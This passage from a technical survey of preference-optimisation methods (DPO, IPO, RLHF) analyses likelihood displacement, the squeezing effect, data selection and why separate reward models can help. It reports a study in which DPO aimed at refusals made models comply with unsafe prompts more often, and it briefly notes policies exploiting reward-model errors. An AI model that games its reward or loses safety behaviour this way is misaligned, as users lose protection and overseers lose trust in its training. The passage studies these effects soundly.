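IPO's fixed target can be too small to correct the reference's ranking, as the career-advice pair showed. IPO also controls only the ratio of two answers' probabilities. Azar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that if the data omit one of three answers, infinitely many policies minimise the IPO loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports a practical version of this problem. After training on HH-RLHF, both DPO and IPO models got significantly worse at common-sense and maths benchmarks unrelated to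 the preference data. Models trained with an explicit penalty for moving away from the reference kept their scores.

Results are mixed on whether IPO is better in practice. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), which tests training methods on small puzzles, found that DPO needed a larger β to remain stable, while IPO was less sensitive to β. It reports in the text that IPO beat the fine-tuned starting model on unfamiliar puzzles, but in a figure caption that neither method improved generalisation. Tang and colleagues found little difference between the losses once they had tuned β for each. IPO's main practical advantage may be that β needs less careful tuning.

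### How the chosen answer can lose probability

The error weight controls how much an update widens the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, but that margin can widen even while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

It cannot happen if the policy stores a separate logit for each answer, because a DPO update then raises only the chosen answer's logit. It can happen in a neural network because the answers share features.

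Take three equally likely answers, each described by a single feature. The chosen answer has a feature value of 1, the rejected one 0.9 and a third answer, absent from the data, 5. Each logit is the feature value times a shared weight. The DPO update moves this weight by a small step η times the difference between the first two features, or 0.1η. (Here η absorbs β and the error weight.)

| Answer | Feature | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
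|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 1 | +0.10η | −0.13η |
| Rejected | 0.9 | +0.09η | −0.14η |
| Third | 5 | +0.50η | +0.27η |

An answer gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, here 0.23η. The chosen answer's logit rises by less than that, so its probability falls. The loss still improves because the rejected answer's probability falls slightly faster.

The error weight does not stop this. When the log-ratio difference reaches 0.1 nats, the third answer has a probability of 97 per cent and the chosen answer less than 2 per cent. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.01, so the weight has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.4975. The weight depends on the gap between the two stored answers, which has hardly changed.

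Online reinforcement learning would sample the third answer and score it. If the rewards are 1, 0 and −1, the average policy gradient moves the shared weight by −1.33η, which makes the third answer less likely and the other two more likely.

Displacement, where DPO makes chosen answers less likely, is common but not inevitable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that it is inevitable. The argument starts from the fact that the average log-ratio over answers from the reference policy is minus a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. But that average covers all the reference's answers, and the chosen ones are only half of each pair. In the earlier toy case, DPO's optimum has log-ratios of 0.38 for the better answer and −0.62 for the worse one, so the chosen answer becomes more likely even though the average is negative.

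### Measurements of displacement

Razin and colleagues produced displacement in a nearly minimal setting. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with single-token answers. They briefly fine-tuned each model on the chosen tokens, then trained it with DPO on one prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

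| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, and other spellings of Yes |

The shift in the last row is harmless, since the probability moved to other ways of saying yes. In the other rows, some of it moved to tokens with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues prove that, for a single pair of one-token answers, a token gains the most probability when its output vector points in the same direction as the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. This is the same rule as in the three-answer example, with vectors in place of single numbers. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, so subtracting one from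 the other removes most of what makes "No" mean no, and what remains may point towards "Yes".

For longer answers, they derive the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score from the model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it predicts each next token. The score is the inner product of the two answers' summed hidden states, minus the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. They tested it by training on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, grouped by score. Training on higher-scoring sets lowered the log-probability of the chosen answers more, while training on low-scoring sets raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

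The most worrying result is that training a model with DPO to prefer refusals can make it refuse unsafe prompts less often. Razin and colleagues had two instruction-tuned models write pairs of answers to unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and trained each model on its own pairs. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. For more than 70 per cent of prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other, and some of the probability went to answers that complied.

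The models themselves generated these pairs, so sampling on-policy only at the start of training is not enough to prevent displacement. Sampling throughout training would probably help, because a policy that began to comply would produce compliant answers for the labeler to reject. The test also covered only models of 2 and 8 billion parameters and only unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is usually harmless there.

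Displacement also occurred with IPO, and the theory covers any loss that depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. For a single pair, the error weight multiplies both score vectors equally, so it changes the size of the update but not its direction. Giving badly ranked pairs more weight therefore isn't the root cause of displacement.

### Pushing down answers that are already unlikely

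Ren and Sutherland identified a related mechanism in 2024, which they named the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of an answer that is already very unlikely, most of the freed probability goes to the answer that was already most likely, and other answers lose probability too. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this effect to explain why offline DPO can produce problems such as repetitive text.

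This happens because, with a softmax, lowering a token's log-probability by gradient descent also raises the logits of all the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose four possible next tokens at one position in a rejected answer have probabilities of 70, 20, 9 and 1 per cent. The table shows the result of one step of size 1 when each token's logit is a separate parameter.

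| Token | Before | After pushing down the 1% token | After pushing down the 70% token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| Second | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| Third | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| Fourth | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing down the unlikely token frees less than one percentage point of probability, but the leading token gains ten, mostly from the two tokens with intermediate probabilities. Pushing down the likely token spreads its probability over the alternatives. In the DPO update, the terms proportional to token probability cancel when the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, but not after the two answers diverge, because their tokens then follow different text.

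This is a reason besides coverage to prefer fresh rejected answers, because the policy still assigns them fairly high probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* proposes a simple way to get some of this benefit in offline DPO, by extending the fine-tuning data to make the rejected answers more likely before DPO begins. In its experiments, the probabilities of other answers then fell more slowly. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that updates on rejected answers grow fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply, and instead uses an optimiser that discourages movement in those directions.

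### Is the gradient unbalanced?

*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* attributes DPO's failures to an imbalance between the loss's derivatives for the chosen and rejected answers. It finds that the derivative with respect to each answer's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.001, the rejected answer's derivative is 20 times as large.

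This imbalance is partly an artefact of the choice of variable. Training changes parameters, and a given parameter change alters an answer's probability in proportion to that probability. This factor exactly cancels the imbalance, so the two score vectors have equal and opposite coefficients. A real imbalance can still come from the lengths of the score vectors, since tokens with low probability under the policy produce larger gradients. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes this in vision-language models, where the loss is small for an "easy negative" (a rejected answer that already has low probability under the model), but its gradient can remain disproportionately large and noisy.

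The proposed fix, Balanced-DPO, multiplies the chosen answer's log-ratio by a factor λ and the rejected answer's by 1 − λ, where λ is the rejected answer's share of the two log-probabilities. On SafeRLHF with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the safety rate rose from 68.2 per cent with DPO to 86.2 per cent with Balanced-DPO, and helpfulness improved. On HH-RLHF, the safety rate rose from 78.3 to 81.9 per cent.

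These gains are large, but balancing may not explain them. In the career-advice example, where the policy gives the two answers log-probabilities of −120 and −110, λ is 0.478, so the factors are almost equal and the chosen answer gets slightly less weight, the reverse of the intended correction. If both factors were one half, Balanced-DPO would be ordinary DPO with β halved. The results don't include the obvious control, a DPO run at half the β. A simpler version that rebalanced in both directions did best in a synthetic test but slightly worse than DPO on SafeRLHF, where its training was unstable. The supporting theory also assumes that updates to different answers' logits barely interact, which leaves out the shared features that cause displacement.

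### Do off-policy pairs lose their gradient?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) claim in *P2-DPO* that DPO learns almost nothing from chosen answers that the reference model would rarely produce. The implicit reward has the reference model's probability of the answer in its denominator. They argue that as this probability approaches zero, the reward goes to infinity and the error weight vanishes.

In this argument, the trained policy's probability stays fixed while the reference's shrinks. In standard DPO the policy starts as a copy of the reference, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, even if both policies give the chosen answer a log-probability of −500. The weight falls only as the policy learns to separate the two answers. Olmo 3 also improved when trained on pairs written entirely by outside models, which is hard to reconcile with a vanishing gradient.

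A weaker version of the claim is true. Off-policy pairs start with a gradient but can lose it too early. Suppose a chosen answer has 44 tokens, each with a probability of 1 per cent. Raising each probability to 2 per cent adds about 30 nats to the log-ratio. With β = 0.1 and the rejected answer unchanged, the margin is then about 3 and the weight is below 0.05. The update has nearly stopped, although the policy is still very unlikely to write the chosen answer.

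### Selecting pairs by their implicit reward gap

If pairs with small or negative margins teach the most, a developer could save compute by keeping only those. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) tested this idea in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They computed each pair's implicit margin using a Llama 3 model already trained on preferences, and kept the 10 per cent of pairs with the lowest margins. They then used DPO to train a different model, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. The table gives this model's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. Its win rate before DPO was 2.6 per cent. SDPO is a rival selection method that favours pairs with large margins.

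| Dataset | Lowest 10% by margin | Random 10% | SDPO, 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 18.7 |

The selected pairs beat a random tenth of the data by about one point on every dataset, and did about as well as the full data or better. On Skywork, even the random tenth beat the full dataset, so some of the gain over full training comes from using fewer pairs. Selection and training together took 83 minutes on Skywork, compared with 126 minutes for training on the full dataset.

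Qi and colleagues justify the method by the error weight, which they say is largest at a gap of zero, but the weight keeps rising towards 1 as the gap becomes negative. They set negative gaps aside as undesirable, yet their procedure ranks pairs by signed gap and selects the most negative first. Mislabelled pairs would be concentrated among these. The gaps also come from the model used for selection, whereas the model they then train starts with a weight of 0.5 on every pair. Its own error weight therefore cannot explain why the selected pairs work better at first.

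Their reward-model experiments may show the effect of bad labels. Training on the lowest 5 per cent of SHP gave an accuracy of 62.8 per cent on the RewardBench test, compared with 70.6 per cent for the lowest 10 per cent and 71.1 for the lowest 15. Without a random 5 per cent for comparison, we can't tell whether the 5 per cent set has too many wrong labels or simply too few pairs. Selection also lowered reasoning accuracy on Skywork, where a reward model trained on the selected tenth scored 61.4 per cent, against 63.4 for a random tenth and 83.5 for the full data.

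### What the remedies do to the gradient

Most proposed remedies change the coefficients on the two score vectors:

| Method | Coefficient, chosen answer | Coefficient, rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\sigma(-m)$ | $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ |
| Label smoothing | $\beta(\sigma(-m)-\epsilon)$ | $-\beta(\sigma(-m)-\epsilon)$ |
| Added likelihood term | $\beta\sigma(-m)+\alpha$ | $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ |
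| Softer push on the rejected answer | $\beta\sigma(-m)$ | $-\kappa\beta\sigma(-m)$, with κ below 1 |
| Filtering | DPO's, or 0 | DPO's, or 0 |

Label smoothing treats every label as having a probability ε of being wrong. With ε = 0.1, the weight reaches zero at a margin of 2.2 and then becomes negative, which prevents saturation. Smoothing helps less with flipped labels. When the policy favours the better answer by a margin of 2, smoothing lowers a flipped label's weight only from 0.881 to 0.781, but lowers a correct label's weight from 0.119 to 0.019, so one flipped label outweighs about 41 correct ones instead of seven. Smoothing also leaves the direction of each update unchanged, so it can limit displacement only by ending the movement sooner.

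Adding a likelihood term, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer, does change the gradient's direction. In the three-answer example, the chosen answer gains probability once the term's coefficient α exceeds about 8 per cent of DPO's coefficient. But with only one shared feature, this also narrows the margin between the chosen and rejected answers. A network with many features can often raise both the margin and the chosen answer's probability. Because α never shrinks, the term keeps training the policy to imitate the chosen answer even when the label is wrong or the policy could already do better.

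In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that this term prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusals further. The benefit lasted until they kept more than about 15 per cent of the pairs, when refusals fell again. Their filter removes pairs whose answers have very similar hidden states, while Qi and colleagues select pairs with a small implicit margin. These rules may often conflict, although a pair with similar hidden states can still have a large implicit margin. Neither group tested the other's filter.

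*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* proposes a softer push on rejected answers and reports that it markedly reduces the squeezing effect. Removing that push entirely would probably go too far. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measured the chosen and rejected parts of DPO's update separately. Early in training, the rejected part worked against the direction the model eventually moved in. Later it helped shape the model's behaviour on data unlike the training set, which may be one reason DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

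## Whether a separate reward model adds anything

In practice, training a reward model and then a policy often works better than training the policy directly on preference pairs, as DPO does. This is puzzling because the reward model learns from the same pairs with the same logistic loss, and sampling new answers from the policy adds no human judgments. By the data processing inequality, passing data through an extra step can lose information but never add any, so training a separate reward model should not help. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) try to explain why it often does in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

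### When both routes lead to the same policy

The two routes provably give the same policy under ideal conditions. The simplest version of the theorem leaves out the reference policy and sets β to 1. The online route then maximises the average reward plus the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its answers are. The offline route treats each answer's log-probability as its reward and fits these rewards to the preference pairs.

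Suppose the reward model can represent the same scoring functions as the policy's log-probabilities. Training the reward model and training the policy offline then minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so the reward model's score for an answer equals the offline policy's log-probability for it. Reinforcement learning turns these scores into a policy by making each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. The exponential of a log-probability is the original probability, so the result is the offline policy. For example, if that policy gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the reward model scores them −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, and exponentiating these scores recovers the original probabilities.

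A second theorem covers DPO with a reference policy. It also assumes realisability, meaning the network can represent the policies that minimise the offline loss with and without the reference. Both theorems assume exact optimisation, but neither needs a large dataset or good coverage. Xu and colleagues' subset theorem seems to conflict with these theorems, but the extra DPO solution in their example puts probability on an answer that the reference never gives.

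Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for SPIN, which uses the policy's own answers as the rejected ones. With a linear loss, SPIN's expected update is the same as that of supervised fine-tuning, because the gradient of the policy's log-probability averages to zero over its own answers.

### The summarisation experiments

To test whether the equivalence holds in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO as the optimiser for both routes, so differences between PPO and DPO could not affect the result. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy, learned from the same 93,000 or so pairs, and had only one extra linear layer. In the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair.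 GPT-4o judged the final policies' summaries.

Online DPO had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline DPO when both started from the fine-tuned model and trained for the same number of gradient steps. The gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the data. A round of online DPO, which used no new human labels, also improved the finished offline policy more than a second pass of offline DPO did.

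"Online" is a loose description here, because the policy wrote all the summaries before the updates began. Each online run was therefore a single round of iterated DPO. The online and offline runs also differed in more than their data, because the researchers scaled the logits by ten in the online runs to match the sampling temperature of 0.1, which changes the log-ratios in the DPO loss. They tuned offline DPO carefully, and it scored well above earlier published results, so a badly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain the gap.

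### Five explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues considered five possible reasons for the gap before proposing their own:

| Possible explanation | Test or argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy answers are more informative | The reward model that labels them learned from the same pairs | They add no information about preferences |
| Online training stays closer to the reference | Both routes used the same form of regularisation | The gap remained |
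| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly three times as many prompts for online DPO | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Pairs drawn only from the fine-tuned policy, labelled by GPT-4o | Online DPO still improved the offline policy |
| Reward models generalise better to new answers | Comparison on held-out pairs and new samples | True, but they also did better on familiar kinds of data |

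The argument against on-policy answers is the weakest of these. The samples contain no new preferences, but gradient descent may still learn the old preferences more easily from some answers than from others. When the DeepMind team shuffled its saved online pairs, most of the online advantage disappeared, although the pairs and labels were the same.

The test on narrower data also suggests that the source of the answers matters. Here offline DPO trained on summaries from the fine-tuned policy, and online DPO from the same starting point only roughly matched it. The usual gap had gone, even though offline DPO still had no reward model. Online DPO brought a gain only when it started from the offline policy and used that policy's new summaries. (The labels may have mattered too, since GPT-4o labelled the offline pairs and also judged the results.)

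To test the last explanation, the researchers compared an ordinary reward model with one that sums the policy's token log-probabilities, and with DPO's implicit reward, which also subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities. The ordinary model predicted preferences on held-out pairs best, and DPO's implicit reward predicted them worst. The better predictors also chose better summaries from large sets of samples. However, the ordinary model was trained with ten times the learning rate and half the batch size of the other two, which may account for some of the difference.

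### Why judging can be easier than producing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging answers is often simpler to learn than producing them. In their example of a maze, a model only needs to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall to judge it, but needs to know which way to turn at every point to produce one.

A language model faces a similar problem because it writes one token at a time. Its probability for an early token has to take account of everything that might follow. If a token earns no reward of its own, its value under the optimal policy is

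$$q = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here the average is over the ways the reference policy might finish the answer. Suppose β is 1 and an answer earns a reward of 1 if it ends with a clear recommendation and 0 otherwise. The reference ends this way 90 per cent of the time after one opening word and 10 per cent of the time after another. A reward model needs to learn only what a recommendation looks like. The optimal policy must also multiply the reference's odds of the first opening over the second by (0.9e + 0.1)/(0.1e + 0.9), or 2.17. It must adjust the odds of every other opening too, and these adjustments depend on how the reference tends to finish the answer as well as on the reward.

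This is consistent with the equivalence theorems, which concern the final optimum and not how much data a network needs to get near it. Large networks often learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. If the true reward is simple, the reward model can learn it from relatively little data, and reinforcement learning then finds the matching policy. This effectively limits the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while offline DPO searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that offline training with the same restriction would give the same result as RLHF, again assuming realisability, but they know of no convenient way to impose the restriction without first training a reward model.

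They also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. A much larger one brought no clear improvement. This suggests that judging these summaries is fairly simple, although it doesn't show how hard they are to write.

### Tests where judging is no easier

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging an output is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by shortening the summaries to two words, so that the policy had little to plan. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. A round of online DPO raised the offline policy's win rate by at most about one point.

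The second test returned to longer summaries and replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary's words and their order match a human-written reference. A model effectively needs the reference summary to judge by this score, and a model that can work out the reference can simply output it. Online DPO brought no improvement, although the policy had not reached its limit, since a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

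Both results fit the prediction, but they also fit other explanations. A dataset covers two-word summaries far more easily than long ones, so coverage theory also predicts a smaller gap for the short ones. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have failed to learn the human-written summaries and given poor labels. The explanation behind the prediction also implies that the gap should close with unlimited data, but the gap stayed about constant over the range tested. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the dataset was too small to show the change.

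### Does the implicit reward generalise worse?

Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that DPO's implicit reward ranks answers less accurately than a separate reward model, especially on unfamiliar data. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigate the cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin also led the earlier work on likelihood displacement.)

An implicit reward model is also a policy, but Razin and colleagues prove that it can learn to judge answers without learning to produce good ones. It can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while multiplying the total probability of correct answers by no more than $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a policy that originally produced a correct answer once in $10^{20}$ attempts would still almost never produce one.

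An implicit reward model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to generate them. In one experiment, Pythia-1B was trained to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit reward model ranked 99.3 per cent of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0 per cent for a separate reward model, but it generated no valid routes.

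Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of producing answers may explain why DPO policies perform worse. Swamy and colleagues also use this difficulty to explain why the implicit reward is less accurate on held-out pairs, but Razin and colleagues' result undermines that lower accuracy as evidence for their view.

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the lower accuracy to the implicit reward's dependence on particular words. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's hidden representation of the whole answer, which usually reflects the answer's meaning. Raising the score of one answer therefore tends to raise the scores of others that mean the same thing. DPO, by contrast, raises the probability of specific tokens. Suppose DPO trains a model to prefer "Yes" to "No", with everything except the output layer frozen. The update changes only the output vectors of those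 two tokens, so the logits of "Sure" and "Never" stay the same. Their implicit rewards change by equal amounts and so remain equal. In this setting, the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50 per cent however long training lasts.

In an experiment that trained the whole network, separate and implicit reward models both learned to rank four phrases expressing agreement above four expressing disagreement. When the researchers reworded the phrases, the separate models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2 per cent correctly, far worse than chance. Training the implicit models to favour some phrases of agreement had made them rank other phrases of agreement below disagreement.

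The differences were less extreme on ordinary preference data. The table gives average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
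| Maths | Another maths benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

In the third row, the implicit reward transferred better from chat to maths and code than the separate reward model did, although Xiao and colleagues' survey rates RLHF's generalisation to unfamiliar data as strong and DPO's as weak. Razin and colleagues don't know why. Better classification also doesn't guarantee a better policy. Tang and colleagues' online policies ranked pairs no better than chance but wrote better answers than the offline policies.

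### When the policy or reward model is too weak

A network may be unable to represent the right reward or the right policy, however much data it is trained on. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) works out whether training with or without a separate reward model performs better in each case, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. It measures performance by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

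| What the networks can represent | Better result |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the optimal policy | Equal |
| The true reward, but not the optimal policy | RLHF, or equal |
| The optimal policy, but not the true reward | DPO, or equal |
| Neither, with matching reward and policy classes | Equal, though online DPO can beat both |
| Neither, with one class larger than the other | Either can win |

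If the policy network is weak, RLHF still learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the network can represent, whereas DPO looks for the policy that best predicts the labels, which may be a different one. Sampling fresh answers does not always fix this, as Shi and colleagues show with an example where online DPO does no better than offline DPO. If the reward model is weak, RLHF optimises the wrong scores, a problem that DPO avoids. This could happen in practice, since InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. But when the two models are the same size, Shi and colleagues expect the policy to be weaker than the reward model, because it also has to learn the value of every token.

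They tested these cases with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters). They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, but lost when only the reward model was weak and when both were. When both were strong, RLHF's lead grew when they raised the scale of the rewards, as one would expect if DPO's coefficient levels off at large reward gaps.

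Shi and colleagues also cite Rafailov et al.'s film-review experiment as a case where DPO won because the reward model was weak. But DPO also beat PPO trained on the true rewards.

Shi and colleagues' other main result concerns limited data and formalizes the argument that judging is simpler. Suppose there are $n$ preference pairs and the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model that exploits this sparsity can reduce its squared error to about $k\log d/n$, ignoring constants. They construct a task with two-token answers where DPO's error is at least about $d/n$. The value of the first token depends on what the reference model might write next, so the policy has to use many more features than the reward does.

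The reward model's advantage may be modest in practice. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which an effective reward model used 4.2 to 7.5 per cent of its features. With 4,096 features, the formulas then give the reward model an error 1.6 to 2.9 times smaller than DPO's. The lower limit on DPO's error applies only when $n$ is at least on the order of $d^2$, or about 17 million pairs here. The reward model's fast rate requires a search over subsets of features, which is impractical at this size. A method that is practical to compute is guaranteed an error of at most about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. At 17 million pairs, this bound is larger than DPO's lower limit, so it does not establish an advantage.

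Their experiment gives more practical support. They trained reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 safety-related pairs, and the reward models predicted preferences better than the DPO policies when data was scarcer. The experiment again used GPT-2-large, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to current models.

### Accurate scores can still give weak gradients

A policy can exploit errors in a separate reward model, such as a tendency to score long answers too highly. Xiao and colleagues point out that DPO policies also learn shortcuts based on length and style. A reward model can also rank answers correctly but score them so similarly that a policy trained with policy gradients barely learns.

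The reason is clear from the two-answer policy gradient, whose coefficient is $\tfrac12(\Delta-m)$. At the start of training the margin $m$ is zero, so a small reward gap Δ gives a small update. More generally, subtracting the average reward and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives, for one prompt and without the KL penalty,

$$\|\nabla J\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\|\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\|^2}$$

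Reward variance is measured over the policy's own answers. If they all get nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero, even if the scores rank them correctly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also prove, in a simplified setting with a separate logit for each answer, that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the policy far more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

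The researchers tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, using a high-quality reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true human preferences. They trained other reward models on ArmoRM's labels for different mixtures of the policy's own answers and stored answers from UltraFeedback. They also made a version of the true reward that kept its ranking but compressed the gaps between scores. The table shows five of the seven reward models, after the researchers put their scores on a common scale.

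| Reward used for training | Variance on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on stored answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

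The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, including one built to be accurate but improve the policy slowly, so they don't show that accuracy is generally unhelpful.

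The reward model's accuracy mattered more as training continued. With the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could eventually fall as the policy exploited their errors. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward while moving less from the starting policy.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four publicly available reward models, the best reward model differed from one policy to another. One reward model produced the highest variance for every policy and the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and those gains did not carry over to the true reward. A developer therefore cannot tell from a ranking of reward models by benchmark accuracy which one will work best for a particular policy.

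How much this matters depends on the training method. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so uniformly shrinking the reward gaps would not affect its advantages, but the division also magnifies noise when the scores are nearly equal. Online DPO uses only the order of the scores to pick the preferred answer, so compressing the gaps without changing the order would produce the same training pairs.

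## How far samples can be reused before training becomes unstable

Labeling a preference takes a person's time and sampling an answer takes GPU time, so developers would like to use both more than once. They might reuse a human label, an answer a model has already written, or a whole dataset collected for a different model. DPO and policy gradient methods allow different amounts of each kind of reuse.

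### Labels, answers and whole datasets

| What the developer reuses | DPO | Reward model and policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Every pass trains on the same two answers | The reward model applies them to any number of new answers |
| Generated answers | Any number of times, from any source | A few updates, with a correction |
| A whole dataset, for another model | Trains the other model directly | Trains a new reward model, but the new policy still has to write its own answers |

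The DPO loss can be computed on any labelled pair for any number of epochs (passes over the dataset), but training on those pairs may improve the policy very little. Olmo 3 improved when trained on pairs written entirely by Qwen models, whereas the DeepMind team's policy barely improved when trained on pairs of excellent answers from a finished online run.

RLHF makes more use of each preference label than offline classification does, because a reward model trained on the labels can score new text. Those scores become less reliable as the policy's outputs move further from the reward model's training data.

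Reusing generated answers is difficult in reinforcement learning because, after one update, they come from a slightly older policy, so a second update on them needs a correction.

### Why importance ratios fail on long answers

The standard correction is importance sampling, which reweights old answers by how much more likely the new policy is to write them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\,f(y)\right]$$

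If the policy has become twice as likely to write an answer, each old sample of that answer counts double. The weighted average is correct in expectation as long as the old policy could have written every answer the new one can.

An answer's importance ratio is noisy because, like the answer's probability, it is a product over tokens. A ratio of 1.01 per token multiplies to about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, and a ratio of 0.99 multiplies to about 0.00004. In a batch with both kinds of answer, those with the larger ratio determine almost all of the update.

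Statisticians measure this loss by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give an equally precise average. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation $s$. Then for answers of $T$ tokens, the effective sample size is $e^{-Ts^2}$ times the actual number of samples.

| Spread of the token log-ratios, $s$ | 50 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
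|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.03 | 96% | 41% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 0.005% | Practically zero |

Drift that hardly matters for a short summary can reduce the effective sample size of a batch of long mathematical solutions to less than one answer. Real token ratios are not independent, but *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on maths, reasoning and tool-use benchmarks. Old answers produced a few very large weights, the answers with those weights dominated the update, and a sharp fall in effective sample size reliably predicted noisier gradients.

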